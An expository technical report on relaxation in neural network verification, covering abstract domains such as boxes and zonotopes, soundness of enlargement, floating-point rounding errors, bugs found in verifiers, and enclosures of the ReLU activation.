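# Relaxation in neural network verification: replacing an abstract element by a larger one

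## What is an abstract element, and what does it mean to enlarge one?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some range. A common method is to describe the range by a simple geometric shape, compute for each layer a new shape that contains every value the layer can produce, and check the last shape against the requirement. Relaxation means replacing one of these shapes with a larger one. This keeps the proof valid and usually saves memory and time. It usually reduces precision, though in some cases the final answer is more precise.

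### Networks, properties and the limits of testing

A feedforward network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers into another. Most of this report needs only two kinds of layer. An affine layer computes Wx + b, where the weight matrix W and bias vector b are fixed after training. A ReLU ("rectified linear unit") layer applies max(0, x) to every coordinate, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. In a classifier, the last layer has one output per class, and the prediction is the class with the largest output.

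A property consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. In one example, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) takes a greyscale image c of class 1, lets each pixel's brightness change by at most 0.1, and requires the network to classify every resulting image as class 1. Local robustness, the property researchers have studied most, generalizes this example by replacing 0.1 with a bound ε. Other properties concern safety more directly, such as the requirement that a collision-avoidance network tell the aircraft to turn right when an intruder approaches from the left.

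Testing cannot prove such a property, because the region contains infinitely many images. Computer arithmetic makes the number finite, but there are still too many to test. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a picture of a handwritten 8 in which 84 bright pixels may each become brighter. With 64-bit numbers, that allows more than 10^1154 pictures. A million passed tests leave nearly all of them unexamined, and small, deliberately chosen changes to an image are known to fool networks that score well on ordinary tests.

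Exact methods translate a ReLU network into logical constraints and pass these to a solver, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. The method of following shapes gives up exactness to handle larger networks. Gehr and colleagues used it to prove the property of the 8 for a convolutional network in a single run.

### Describing infinitely many vectors with a few numbers

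The method is a form of abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary programs. Its basic object is the abstract element, a finite list of numbers that describes a possibly infinite set of activation vectors. The set that an element A describes is called its concretization, written γ(A). It is useful to distinguish the description from the set because two different descriptions of the same set can lead to different results later.

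An abstract domain is a family of elements of one kind, such as boxes, with the operations on them. The most important operation is the abstract transformer, which carries an element through a layer. If the layer computes f, its transformer f# has to satisfy

f(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(f#(A)),

so that the new element contains every true output, possibly with some extra points that no input produces.

A verifier starts from an element that contains the input region, applies one transformer after another, and checks whether the final element lies wholly inside the set of acceptable outputs. If it does, the property holds. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown", because the points outside the acceptable set may be real outputs or may come only from the approximation. Such a verifier is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved, but it is not complete, because it can fail to prove a true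 one. How often it fails depends on its precision at the output, where precision means how close the computed set or bound is to the true one. For single elements, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, call D more precise than D' when γ(D) ⊆ γ(D'). Two elements that overlap without either containing the other are incomparable.

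### Boxes, zonotopes, segments and unions

Gehr and colleagues illustrate several kinds of abstract element using four points in the plane, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The examples below use the same points for each kind.

A box gives a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate:

{x : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i}.

Describing a box in n dimensions takes 2n numbers. The smallest box around the four points is [0, 2] × [1, 3]. The set of all images that differ from a given image by at most ε in each pixel is itself a box, so for local robustness the first abstract element represents the input set exactly.

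A zonotope has a centre c and a number h of fixed vectors g₁, …, g_h, its generators. It consists of all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_h g_h, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1.

The zonotope that Gehr and colleagues draw around the four points has centre (1, 2) and generators (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The generator (0.5, 0.5) moves both coordinates up or down together, so the shape is a hexagon, the box above with its top left and bottom right corners cut off. The hexagon has area 3, compared with 4 for the box. Every zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre, and the range of coordinate j is cⱼ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the generators' j-th entries. Here the ranges are [0, 2] and [1, 3], the same as for the box.

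*RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) writes the generators as the columns of an n × h matrix. Including the centre, describing a zonotope therefore takes n(h + 1) numbers, or eight for the hexagon. The paper calls h/n, the number of generators per dimension, the order of the zonotope.

Some generators affect only one coordinate, and a whole column of numbers is a wasteful way to store them. The hybrid zonotope keeps such errors in a separate box term. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, trace the domain to work by Goubault and Putot in 2008 and describe coordinate v by

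c_v + b_v β_v + e_v1 ε₁ + … + e_vm ε_m,

where all the β and ε range over [−1, 1]. Each coordinate has its own β_v, while all coordinates share the errors ε₁ to ε_m. (Control theory uses the name "hybrid zonotope" for a different set, one with binary variables.) The storage comes to n(m + 2) numbers. For the hexagon the box term is (0.5, 0.5) and there is one shared error with coefficients (0.5, 0.5), so six numbers describe what took eight before. With m = 0 only a box remains.

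A line segment between points p and q is the set

{p + t(q − p) : 0 ≤ t ≤ 1},

and its two endpoints take 2n numbers. The segment from (0, 1) to (2, 2) is also a zonotope, with centre (1, 1.5) and the single generator (1, 0.5). Segments look too thin to be of use, but they fit one important task. A generative model turns a short code into an image, and moving along a straight line between two codes can turn a head from one side to the other. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, verify classifiers on all the images along such a line with a system called ApproxLine. An affine layer maps a segment to a segment, and a ReLU layer bends it wherever a coordinate crosses zero, so after some layers the line has become a chain of many segments.

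Such a chain calls for a finite union, an element made of k simpler elements with

γ(A) = γ(A₁) ∪ … ∪ γ(A_k).

The segment from (0, 1) to (1, 1) together with the box [1, 2] × [2, 3] covers the four points and leaves out the point (1, 1.5). No convex shape can do that, because (1, 1.5) lies on the line between (1, 1) and (1, 3). ApproxLine uses unions of segments and boxes, so it captures infinite sets that are far from convex. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) describes its published successor, GenProve, which does the same. AI2 allows unions of a limited number of zonotopes.

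The sizes differ greatly in practice. The last column below shows how many numbers there are for a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit (n = 784), with every entry written out.

| Element | Numbers in n dimensions | Example with n = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 2n | 1,568 |
| Zonotope with h generators | n(h + 1) | 615,440 for h = 784 |
| Hybrid zonotope with m shared errors | n(m + 2) | 79,968 for m = 100 |
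| Line segment | 2n | 1,568 |
| Union of k boxes or segments | 2kn, or (k + 1)n for an unbroken chain of segments | 1,568,000 for 1,000 separate parts |

None of these domains is best for every network, and working tools often offer several. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) presents one such verifier, PyRAT.

### The same layer applied to a box and to a zonotope

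What the extra numbers buy shows up when a layer mixes the coordinates. Take the affine layer from Gehr and colleagues' example,

y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂,

and suppose the property to prove is y₁ ≥ −2. It is true for the four points, whose values of y₁ are −1, 1, −1 and 2.

For the box, x₁ lies in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3], so 2x₁ − x₂ ranges from 0 − 3 = −3 to 4 − 1 = 3. The box transformer returns [−3, 3] × [1, 3], and the proof fails.

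For the zonotope, write x₁ = 1 + 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂ and x₂ = 2 + 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₃. Substituting gives

y₁ = 0.5β₁ + β₂ − 0.5β₃,

which ranges over [−2, 2], and the proof succeeds. The gain comes entirely from β₁. It enters 2x₁ with coefficient 1 and x₂ with coefficient 0.5, and the subtraction leaves 0.5. A box has nowhere to record that part of the variation in x₁ and x₂ is the same variation, so its transformer has to allow for the worst of each at once, and the two contributions add up to 1.5.

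Both domains gave x₁ and x₂ the same ranges before the layer. They differed only in how they let the coordinates vary together, which did not affect the bounds until a layer combined the coordinates. Albarghouthi gives an extreme case, a network that computes x + (−x), which is always 0. For inputs between 0 and 1, the box analysis returns [−1, 1] and the zonotope analysis returns exactly 0.

The hybrid form of the hexagon is less precise than the full zonotope but more precise than the box. Its transformer treats the shared error as a zonotope would, but the box term has to stay a box term, with 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second. The range of y₁ is again [−2, 2], and the output has area 7. The full zonotope gives 6, which is the area of the hexagon's true image, and the box gives 12. The hybrid form and the full zonotope therefore produce different outputs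 even though they describe the same hexagon. Mirman, Singh and Vechev use this in what they call correlation layers, which turn chosen parts of the box term into shared errors. This leaves the set of points unchanged and makes the results of later layers more precise.

### Enlarging an element

Relaxation replaces an abstract element A by another element A' with

γ(A) ⊆ γ(A').

The analysis then continues from A' instead of A. Because A' still contains every value the network can reach, a proof that uses A' also holds for the original inputs.

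In the example, replacing the hexagon with the box before the affine layer halves the storage from eight numbers to four and leaves the range of each coordinate unchanged. After the affine layer, however, the bound on y₁ is [−3, 3] instead of [−2, 2], which is too loose to prove the property. Comparing the coordinate ranges before the layer would not have shown this loss of precision.

The operation has different names in different domains. For ApproxLine, Mirman and colleagues call such operations relaxation operators. One replaces a segment with its bounding box, and another replaces several boxes with a common one. For zonotopes, the usual term is order reduction, which means enclosing a zonotope in another that has fewer generators. Hybrid zonotopes have decorrelation layers, which in their simplest form add the absolute values of a coordinate's shared coefficients to its box term and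 delete the shared errors. In the example, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the result is the box with centre (1, 2) and radius 1, which is again [0, 2] × [1, 3].

### Two other meanings of the word

In this literature, "relaxation" more often has a different sense. A "convex relaxation" usually concerns an activation function. The graph of ReLU has a bend at zero, and many verifiers replace it with a convex region that contains it, because convex regions are easier to compute with. This enlarges the description of the function, which in turn produces a larger element. The ApproxLine paper uses the word in both senses, for its own operators and for the methods it compares them with. Below, "relaxation" alone means enlarging an element that the analysis already holds, and "relaxation of the activation function" refers to the other sense.

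Optimisation has an older meaning. Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0. One can describe the output y exactly by four inequalities and a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

With a = 1 the constraints force y = x, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. These switches make the problem hard, since a network with a thousand of them has 2^1000 settings. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 removes the difficulty but admits some false solutions. In optimisation, dropping the integer requirement like this is called relaxation. For a single ReLU it produces the smallest convex region around the graph, which helps explain why the two vocabularies have become mixed. Reluplex, an exact algorithm that Albarghouthi describes, uses similar reasoning. It first deletes the ReLU constraints and solves what is left. If this weaker problem has no solution,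 neither does the original.

### Forced and chosen enlargement

Much of the enlargement in an analysis is unavoidable because the abstract domain contains no element for the exact set. For example, the image of a box under an affine layer is in general a slanted shape, so a verifier that works with boxes has to put a new box around it. Zonotopes pass through affine layers exactly, but when the input to a ReLU can be negative or positive, the true output is in general no longer a zonotope and has to be enclosed in one. The designer can still have a choice of enclosure. Singh and colleagues point out that zonotopes have no best transformer for such a ReLU, so the designer has to pick one of many possible enclosures.

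In other cases the analyst already has the exact set, or at least a tighter one, and chooses to replace it with a larger one. ApproxLine could keep every segment through the whole network and be exact. A network designer chooses where to insert a decorrelation layer, which changes nothing when the network runs on a real input. The cap on unions in AI2 is partly deliberate and partly forced, because the user sets the limit but the program has to merge some parts once their number exceeds it. Relaxation in the strict sense is the deliberate kind of enlargement. Unlike the forced kind, it raises the question of why anyone would do it.

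The first reason to enlarge an element is to keep its representation small. Zonotopes gain generators as they pass through ReLU layers, and the number of segments in a chain can grow exponentially with the number of layers. An analysis that keeps all of them may run out of memory before it reaches the output, so it may have to give up some precision to finish.

The second reason is that enlarging an element can improve precision, which is surprising because A' contains all the points of A and usually more. When every transformer is monotone, meaning that a smaller input element never leads to a larger result, the output element computed from A' is at least as large as the one computed from A. But many transformers for neural networks are not monotone, and with them an analysis that enlarges an element halfway through the network can end with a tighter bound than one that does not.

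## Why does a proof about a larger set still hold for the original one?

A proof about an enlarged set A' also holds for the original set A, because every vector in A is in A'. A verifier relies on this fact at every layer, and a short induction over the layers extends it to the whole network.

### The chain of sets

Let L_0, L_1, …, L_{l−1} be the layers of a network in the order in which they act, and let f be the whole network. X is the set of inputs that the property covers, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. In the ApproxLine paper, Mirman and colleagues reduce the proof of f[X] ⊆ Y to a search for sets A_0, …, A_l that meet three conditions:

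X ⊆ A_0,

L_i[A_i] ⊆ A_{i+1} for every i from 0 to l − 1,

A_l ⊆ Y.

L_i[A_i] is the set of all vectors that layer i produces from vectors in A_i. To keep the formulas short, A_i stands here for the set of points itself, which was γ(A) in the previous section.

To see why these conditions are enough, let x be any input in X. Let x_0 = x and x_{i+1} = L_i(x_i), so that x_l = f(x). We claim that x_i lies in A_i for every i.

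- Start: x_0 lies in X, and X ⊆ A_0.
- Step: if x_i lies in A_i, then x_{i+1} = L_i(x_i) lies in L_i[A_i], and therefore in A_{i+1}.
- End: f(x) = x_l lies in A_l, and A_l ⊆ Y.

The choice of x was arbitrary, so f[X] ⊆ Y.

Suppose the verifier enlarges A_i to A_i' before layer i and computes the next set from A_i', so that L_i[A_i'] ⊆ A_{i+1}. Only one line of the proof changes. If x_i lies in A_i, it also lies in A_i', so x_{i+1} lies in L_i[A_i'] and therefore in A_{i+1}. The verifier can do this at any layer, any number of times. Relaxation can also be seen as the transformer for an extra layer that returns its input unchanged. Adding this layer does not alter f, and its transformer is sound exactly when A_i ⊆ A_i'.

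The proof does not depend on how the verifier chose A_i', whether by a rule of thumb, a learned model or a coin toss. A bad choice can reduce precision but cannot make the verifier unsound. Soundness does not require monotone transformers, because each transformer only has to cover the true outputs for the element it receives, and the proof never compares the run that enlarges a set with the run that does not. The argument also works for other objects, such as sets of probability distributions, if the same three inclusions hold.

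### What "proved" and "unknown" mean

Take a small network with one input and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

and let x lie between 0 and 2. The true output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. A box analysis finds that the first term lies in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1], and it concludes that y lies in [−1, 2]. The table applies this one result to three different requirements.

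| | Proved | Unknown because the set is loose | Unknown because of a real violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | y ≤ 2.5 | y ≤ 1.5 | y ≤ 0.5 |
| Computed maximum | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| True maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A "proved" result is reliable because the computed maximum is never below the true one. But the verifier returns "unknown" for both y ≤ 1.5, which is true, and y ≤ 0.5, which is false, and the interval [−1, 2] is not enough to tell them apart.

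Designers accept this one-sided error because a false proof can put an unsafe network into service, while an unnecessary "unknown" requires more computing time or a manual check. But soundness alone does not make a verifier useful. For example, replacing A_i with the set of all vectors is a valid relaxation, but the verifier can then prove almost no properties.

### What enlargement loses, and why shrinking is unsafe

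In the same example, an exact analysis tracks the pair of hidden values (ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1)). As x goes from 0 to 2, this pair moves along two line segments, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). Keeping both segments gives the true range of y, [0, 1], which proves y ≤ 1.5. Replacing them with their bounding box [0, 2] × [0, 1] gives [−1, 2], which is too wide to prove y ≤ 1.5 even though it is true, so relaxation does not preserve completeness.

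Relaxation also does not guarantee the tightest possible bounds. The computed maximum of 2 is a valid upper bound, but no input reaches it, so it is a poor measure of how badly the network can behave.

Relaxation also makes apparent counterexamples unreliable. The value y = 2 comes from the corner (2, 0) of the box, but no input leads to this corner, because a first hidden value of 2 requires x = 2, which makes the second hidden value 1. To establish a violation, someone has to find an actual input and run the network on it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the annual competition for verifiers applies this principle when tools disagree, placing the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. The organisers run the network on the input that tool submits and ignore any output values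 it supplies, but there is no equally simple test for the answer "proved".

Shrinking a set can break the induction. Suppose the verifier keeps only the part of the box where the first hidden value is at most 0.4. It then computes y ≤ 0.4 and reports y ≤ 0.5 as proved, although x = 1 gives y = 1. The discarded part contained the hidden values for x = 1, so the step "x_i lies in A_i" fails for that input. A verifier may discard points only after it has shown that no input reaches them, as with the corner (2, 0). Testing on a sample of inputs is an extreme case of shrinking, because it replaces X with finitely many of its points.

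The direction is reversed for Y, the set of acceptable outputs. Shrinking Y makes the requirement stricter, so a proof for the smaller set still holds for the original. Enlarging Y would admit unacceptable outputs.

### Smaller networks and poisoned training data

The same reasoning allows a verifier to replace the network itself. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) merges neurons of a ReLU network N with a single output to obtain a smaller network N̄ such that N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every input x. If N̄ never exceeds a limit c, neither does N. Because some merges would break this inequality, the method first splits each hidden neuron into at most four copies, sorted by the sign of their outgoing weights and by whether a larger value raises or lowers the output. It then merges only copies of the same kind. For example, suppose two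 neurons receive the same non-negative value v with weights 1 and 3 and pass their results to the output with weights 2 and 5. Together they contribute 2v + 15v = 17v. A single neuron with the larger incoming weight, 3, and the sum of the outgoing weights, 7, contributes 21v, which is at least as large. Repeated merging can reduce every hidden layer to four neurons or fewer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses reduced networks that return intervals containing the original outputs. It looks for a set of pixels that, once fixed, guarantees the classification even if the other pixels change slightly. Any set that suffices for the reduced network also suffices for the original, which may have other sufficient sets that fail on the reduced network.

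The chain can also start with the training data, before the network exists. In a poisoning attack, someone alters this data to change the trained model. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) treats training and prediction as one function whose inputs are the training set and a test example. It lets each number in the data vary within a small interval and follows these intervals through every forward pass, gradient and parameter update. Each parameter of the final model is then an interval, and together the intervals contain every model that the permitted poisoning could produce. If every model in these intervals classifies the test example correctly, no such attack could have changed the prediction. The intervals become much wider than necessary, because each layer now multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain inputs, and training repeats such steps many times. With the fast multiplication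 rule that FullCert uses, a weight in [1, 3] and an input in [0, 2] give a product in [−2, 6], while the true range is [0, 6].

### Points that rounding leaves out

The induction assumes that each layer L_i computes with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which hold a limited number of digits, so they round after most operations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes rounding in the network, which makes the deployed function differ slightly from f, from rounding in the certifier (a verifier for robustness) when it computes bounds. In either case, an actual output can fall just outside the computed set.

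*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic this function always increases with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic the input 15 gives 0.9375 and the slightly larger input 15.0000029 gives 0.9374999. A box transformer that evaluates an increasing function only at the two ends of an interval therefore returns an upper bound of 0.9374999 for inputs between 14 and 15.0000029, which is below the network's actual output at 15. Checking only the ends is valid for the exact function, but L_i[A_i] ⊆ A_{i+1} fails for the function the network computes in 32-bit arithmetic.

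The order of additions also affects the result, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round to different values, so two programs with the same weights can produce different outputs. Manino and colleagues point out that common file formats for networks do not record enough detail to determine what the deployed program will compute.

Murray tested how serious the problem is for a certifier with unusually strong guarantees. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes this certifier, a program by Tobler and colleagues, who proved its code correct with the verification tool Dafny. The program computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the winning class's lead over another class can change as the input changes. If the lead exceeds Lε, no change of size ε can overturn the prediction. The program calculates with exact fractions,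 so its own arithmetic has no rounding, but its guarantee still assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic.

Murray found inputs with false certificates for each of three image classifiers that run in 32-bit arithmetic. The values of ε were roughly between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 16-bit arithmetic, they rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. A search around the certified test images found no false certificates at the values of ε that researchers normally use for these classifiers (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141).

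The result changed when Murray assumed an attacker who controls the weights. The attack adds a constant of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts its effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the large numbers cause large rounding errors. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the permitted distance that the network classified differently. The corresponding attacks produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. These are 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates, and the true numbers may be higher because the search can miss cases. Rounding therefore seems to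 be a minor problem for ordinary networks at the usual values of ε, but it is a serious one if the person who supplies the network has a reason to cheat.

Murray repairs this with another enlargement, bounding how far the floating-point outputs can differ from the exact ones anywhere within distance ε of the input. The method certifies the input only if the lead is large enough to cover this rounding error as well. A larger L would not be enough, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray proved the method correct in the proof assistant Rocq, but the experiments used a separate, unproved Python implementation. That program rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. Allowing for rounding error eliminated few other certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment recovered most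 of the loss.

A cruder allowance for rounding can make a verifier certify far less. GPUPoly is a graphics-processor version of ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding. In its distributed form and with 32-bit arithmetic, GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of the five image models in Murray's comparison.

A more direct approach is to verify the network as a computer program, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs whose correct verdicts were known in advance. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and none on the rest. About one in five verdicts was therefore wrong, including both false proofs and false alarms, so these tools cannot yet be used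 to check other verifiers.

### Wrong transformers and wrong code

Rounding errors are small, but a mistake in a transformer can leave out a large part of the true output. One source of such mistakes is a rule that works for one kind of network but not another. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) gives an example for a method that merges neurons and gives the merged neuron intervals of weights. The network has two hidden neurons, h₁ = σ(x) and h₂ = σ(−x), and three outputs, h₁ + h₂, h₁ and h₂. After the merge, the single hidden neuron has no negative outgoing weights, so no two outputs can have opposite signs. This causes no harm if σ is ReLU. At x = 1, the true outputs are 1, 1 and 0, and the merged network covers them. But leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a constant, here 0.5, instead of replacing them with zero. The true outputs at x = 1 are then 0.5, 1 and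 −0.5, which no choice of weights can reproduce because 1 and −0.5 have opposite signs. The paper derives the exact conditions an activation function must meet for such a merge to be sound.

Even a correct rule can be implemented incorrectly. Such errors are hard to detect because, when every tool either proves a property or gives up, nobody knows whether the property actually holds. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points while classifying nearly all the surrounding points correctly. They kept only the points that strong automated attacks failed to find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples, each to a different property. A verifier that reports any of these properties as proved must contain an error.

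Three well-established verifiers did so. The table converts the published percentages into counts. The first two verifiers split hard problems into parts, by the state of individual neurons or by regions of the input.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, dividing by neurons | 10 | two with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, dividing by inputs | 7 | two with average pooling |
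| NeuralSAT, dividing by neurons | 10 | two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, dividing by inputs | 4 | two with average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | one with tanh activations, two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 | none |

The α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT errors both came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools rely on. The errors involved average pooling, which replaces each small window of an image with its mean. The library treated the "stride", the distance between neighbouring windows, as always equal to the window's width, so it returned wrong bounds without a warning when the two differed. Its developers corrected the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases, and both tools adopted the correction. The cause of the Marabou errors remains unknown, though Marabou's developers suspect the interaction with an external solver.

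Competitions have usually checked verifiers by comparing their answers, but here two tools agreed on false proofs because they shared a library. Comparison also helps little when only one tool can solve a problem. At the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every property in a set of vision transformer problems as proved, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later established that these results were unsound.

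The competition now penalises errors heavily. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The organisers also adopted SoundnessBench as a benchmark. For one tool they recorded 437 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. This figure includes violations that the tool reported without a valid input to support them, so at most 437 were false proofs.

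### Checking the transformers automatically

Benchmarks can reveal errors but cannot rule them out, so designers have accompanied new transformers with proofs on paper. These proofs take expertise and cover only the published version, which programmers often change later to make it faster. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a system that automates the proof. The designer writes the abstract domain and its transformers in a small language, ConstraintFlow, and ProveSound checks each transformer for all networks up to a chosen layer size.

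ProveSound uses symbols in place of a particular network. It introduces unknowns for the values that enter an operation and for their bounds, and assumes these bounds hold. It then calculates the true output and the new bounds, and uses an automatic solver to check whether any values of the unknowns put the output outside the new bounds. If none do, the transformer is sound.

For a ReLU whose input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, a common upper bound on the output is u(x − l)/(u − l), and the solver finds no x for which the output exceeds it. If the designer forgets the "− l" in the numerator, the solver can return the counterexample l = −1, u = 1 and x = 1, where the bound is 0.5 but the true output is 1.

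ProveSound verified the transformers of several established certifiers, including ones based on boxes, zonotopes and hybrid zonotopes. The operations included affine layers, several kinds of pooling, and activation functions such as ReLU. Checking a ReLU transformer took at most about 1.5 seconds, while affine layers with up to 2,048 neurons took from 25 seconds to 15 minutes, depending on the certifier. ProveSound also verified a less precise variant of DeepPoly, a certifier that bounds each neuron by linear expressions in earlier neurons. The original DeepPoly traces these expressions back to the input layer, while the variant stops after two layers to save time, a kind of shortcut that the original paper proof does not cover.

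These results have three limits. ProveSound caught errors that the researchers had inserted at random, so the experiments do not show how often published transformers are wrong. The evaluation left out sigmoid and tanh because they may give the solver undecidable problems. Finally, ProveSound checks the mathematics as the designer states it in ConstraintFlow, using real numbers, so it would miss the rounding problems and mistakes like the one in auto_LiRPA, where the library's code departs from the intended formula.

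An automatic check also makes it safer to accept transformers from an unreliable source. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), language models generate transformers, and the system validates them and uses a cost function to guide further attempts. The system produced sound transformers for functions such as GELU and ELU, which previously had no generally sound one. Where hand-written transformers already existed, the generated ones were as precise.

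One can also catch errors in the code by checking each answer instead of the program that produced it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that a mature verifier is too large and complex to prove fully correct. The verifier can instead output evidence for each result, which a much smaller program then checks. The sets A_0, …, A_l are a natural form of such evidence, because anyone can test the three inclusions without knowing how the verifier found the sets or why it enlarged some.

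The checker has to be trustworthy too. An early checker, written in C++, could have the same rounding and programming errors as the verifiers. Its successor has a formal proof of correctness and avoids floating-point imprecision. Proof checking is not yet standard practice. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods depend on a specific verifier, and Kaulen and colleagues describe machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

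## Why does almost every activation function force an enlargement?

An activation function usually maps a set in the abstract domain to one that the domain does not contain, so the abstract transformer has to return a larger element.

For example, let x lie between −1 and 2, and suppose a layer has two neurons with inputs x + 1 and x. The possible pairs of inputs form a line segment from (0, −1) to (3, 2), which is a zonotope with a single generator. ReLU leaves the first coordinate unchanged and replaces negative values of the second with zero. The result is a bent line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (3, 2). It is neither convex nor symmetric about a centre, so any zonotope around it contains extra points.

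Boxes don't need to be enlarged under ReLU, because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, it maps the box [0, 3] × [−1, 2] exactly onto the box [0, 3] × [0, 2]. However, a box doesn't record how a neuron's output depends on its input.

ReLU forces no enlargement in a neuron whose input cannot change sign. If the input lies in [l, u], the output equals the input when l ≥ 0 and is zero when u ≤ 0. Only neurons with l < 0 < u, which researchers call unstable, force an enlargement. Smooth functions such as tanh force one on every interval, because their graphs curve on every interval.

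Richer domains can handle ReLU more precisely, but they have drawbacks. In their 2025 monograph, Singh and colleagues describe tropical polyhedra, which represent ReLU exactly but lose precision in affine layers. General polyhedra handle affine layers exactly and allow a best transformer for ReLU, but the computation that transformer requires grows exponentially.

### Enclosing one ReLU

Let y = max(0, x) for one unstable neuron. Later layers may combine y with other neurons that also depend on x, so it helps to enclose all the pairs (x, y), not just the range of y. These pairs form the graph of ReLU, which runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then to (u, u).

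The straight line between the two ends of the graph gives the upper limit from the ProveSound example:

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For negative x, u(x − l)/(u − l) is at least 0. For positive x, the inequality x ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) simplifies to x ≤ u, which is true. Four common enclosures differ mainly in how they bound the graph from below.

**The triangle** uses both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. It is the same convex region that came from relaxing the switch a earlier. Its base has length −l and its height is u, so its area is −lu/2.

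**The two-line enclosure** of DeepPoly and of CROWN, a closely related method, has a single lower line y ≥ αx. Any α from 0 to 1 is sound, because αx is at most 0 when x is negative and at most x when x is positive. The vertical gap between the lines is −αl at the left end and (1 − α)u at the right end, so the area is

(u − l)(−αl + (1 − α)u)/2.

This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at α = 0 or α = 1. DeepPoly compares the two and chooses the one that gives the smaller value, which is y ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l and y ≥ x otherwise (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*).

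**The parallelogram** is the usual choice for zonotopes. A zonotope is symmetric about its center, so the lower edge must be parallel to the upper one, with slope u/(u − l). The highest such line that never rises above the graph passes through the origin. The edges are −lu/(u − l) apart vertically, so the area is −lu, twice that of the triangle.

**The box** allows every y between 0 and u, whatever the value of x. Its area is u(u − l).

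The table gives the results for l = −1 and u = 2.

| Enclosure | Limits on y for −1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | Area | Smallest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ (2x + 2)/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two lines, α = 1 | x ≤ y ≤ (2x + 2)/3 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Parallelogram | 2x/3 ≤ y ≤ (2x + 2)/3 | 2 | −2/3 |
| Two lines, α = 0 | 0 ≤ y ≤ (2x + 2)/3 | 3 | 0 |
| Box | 0 ≤ y ≤ 2 | 6 | 0 |

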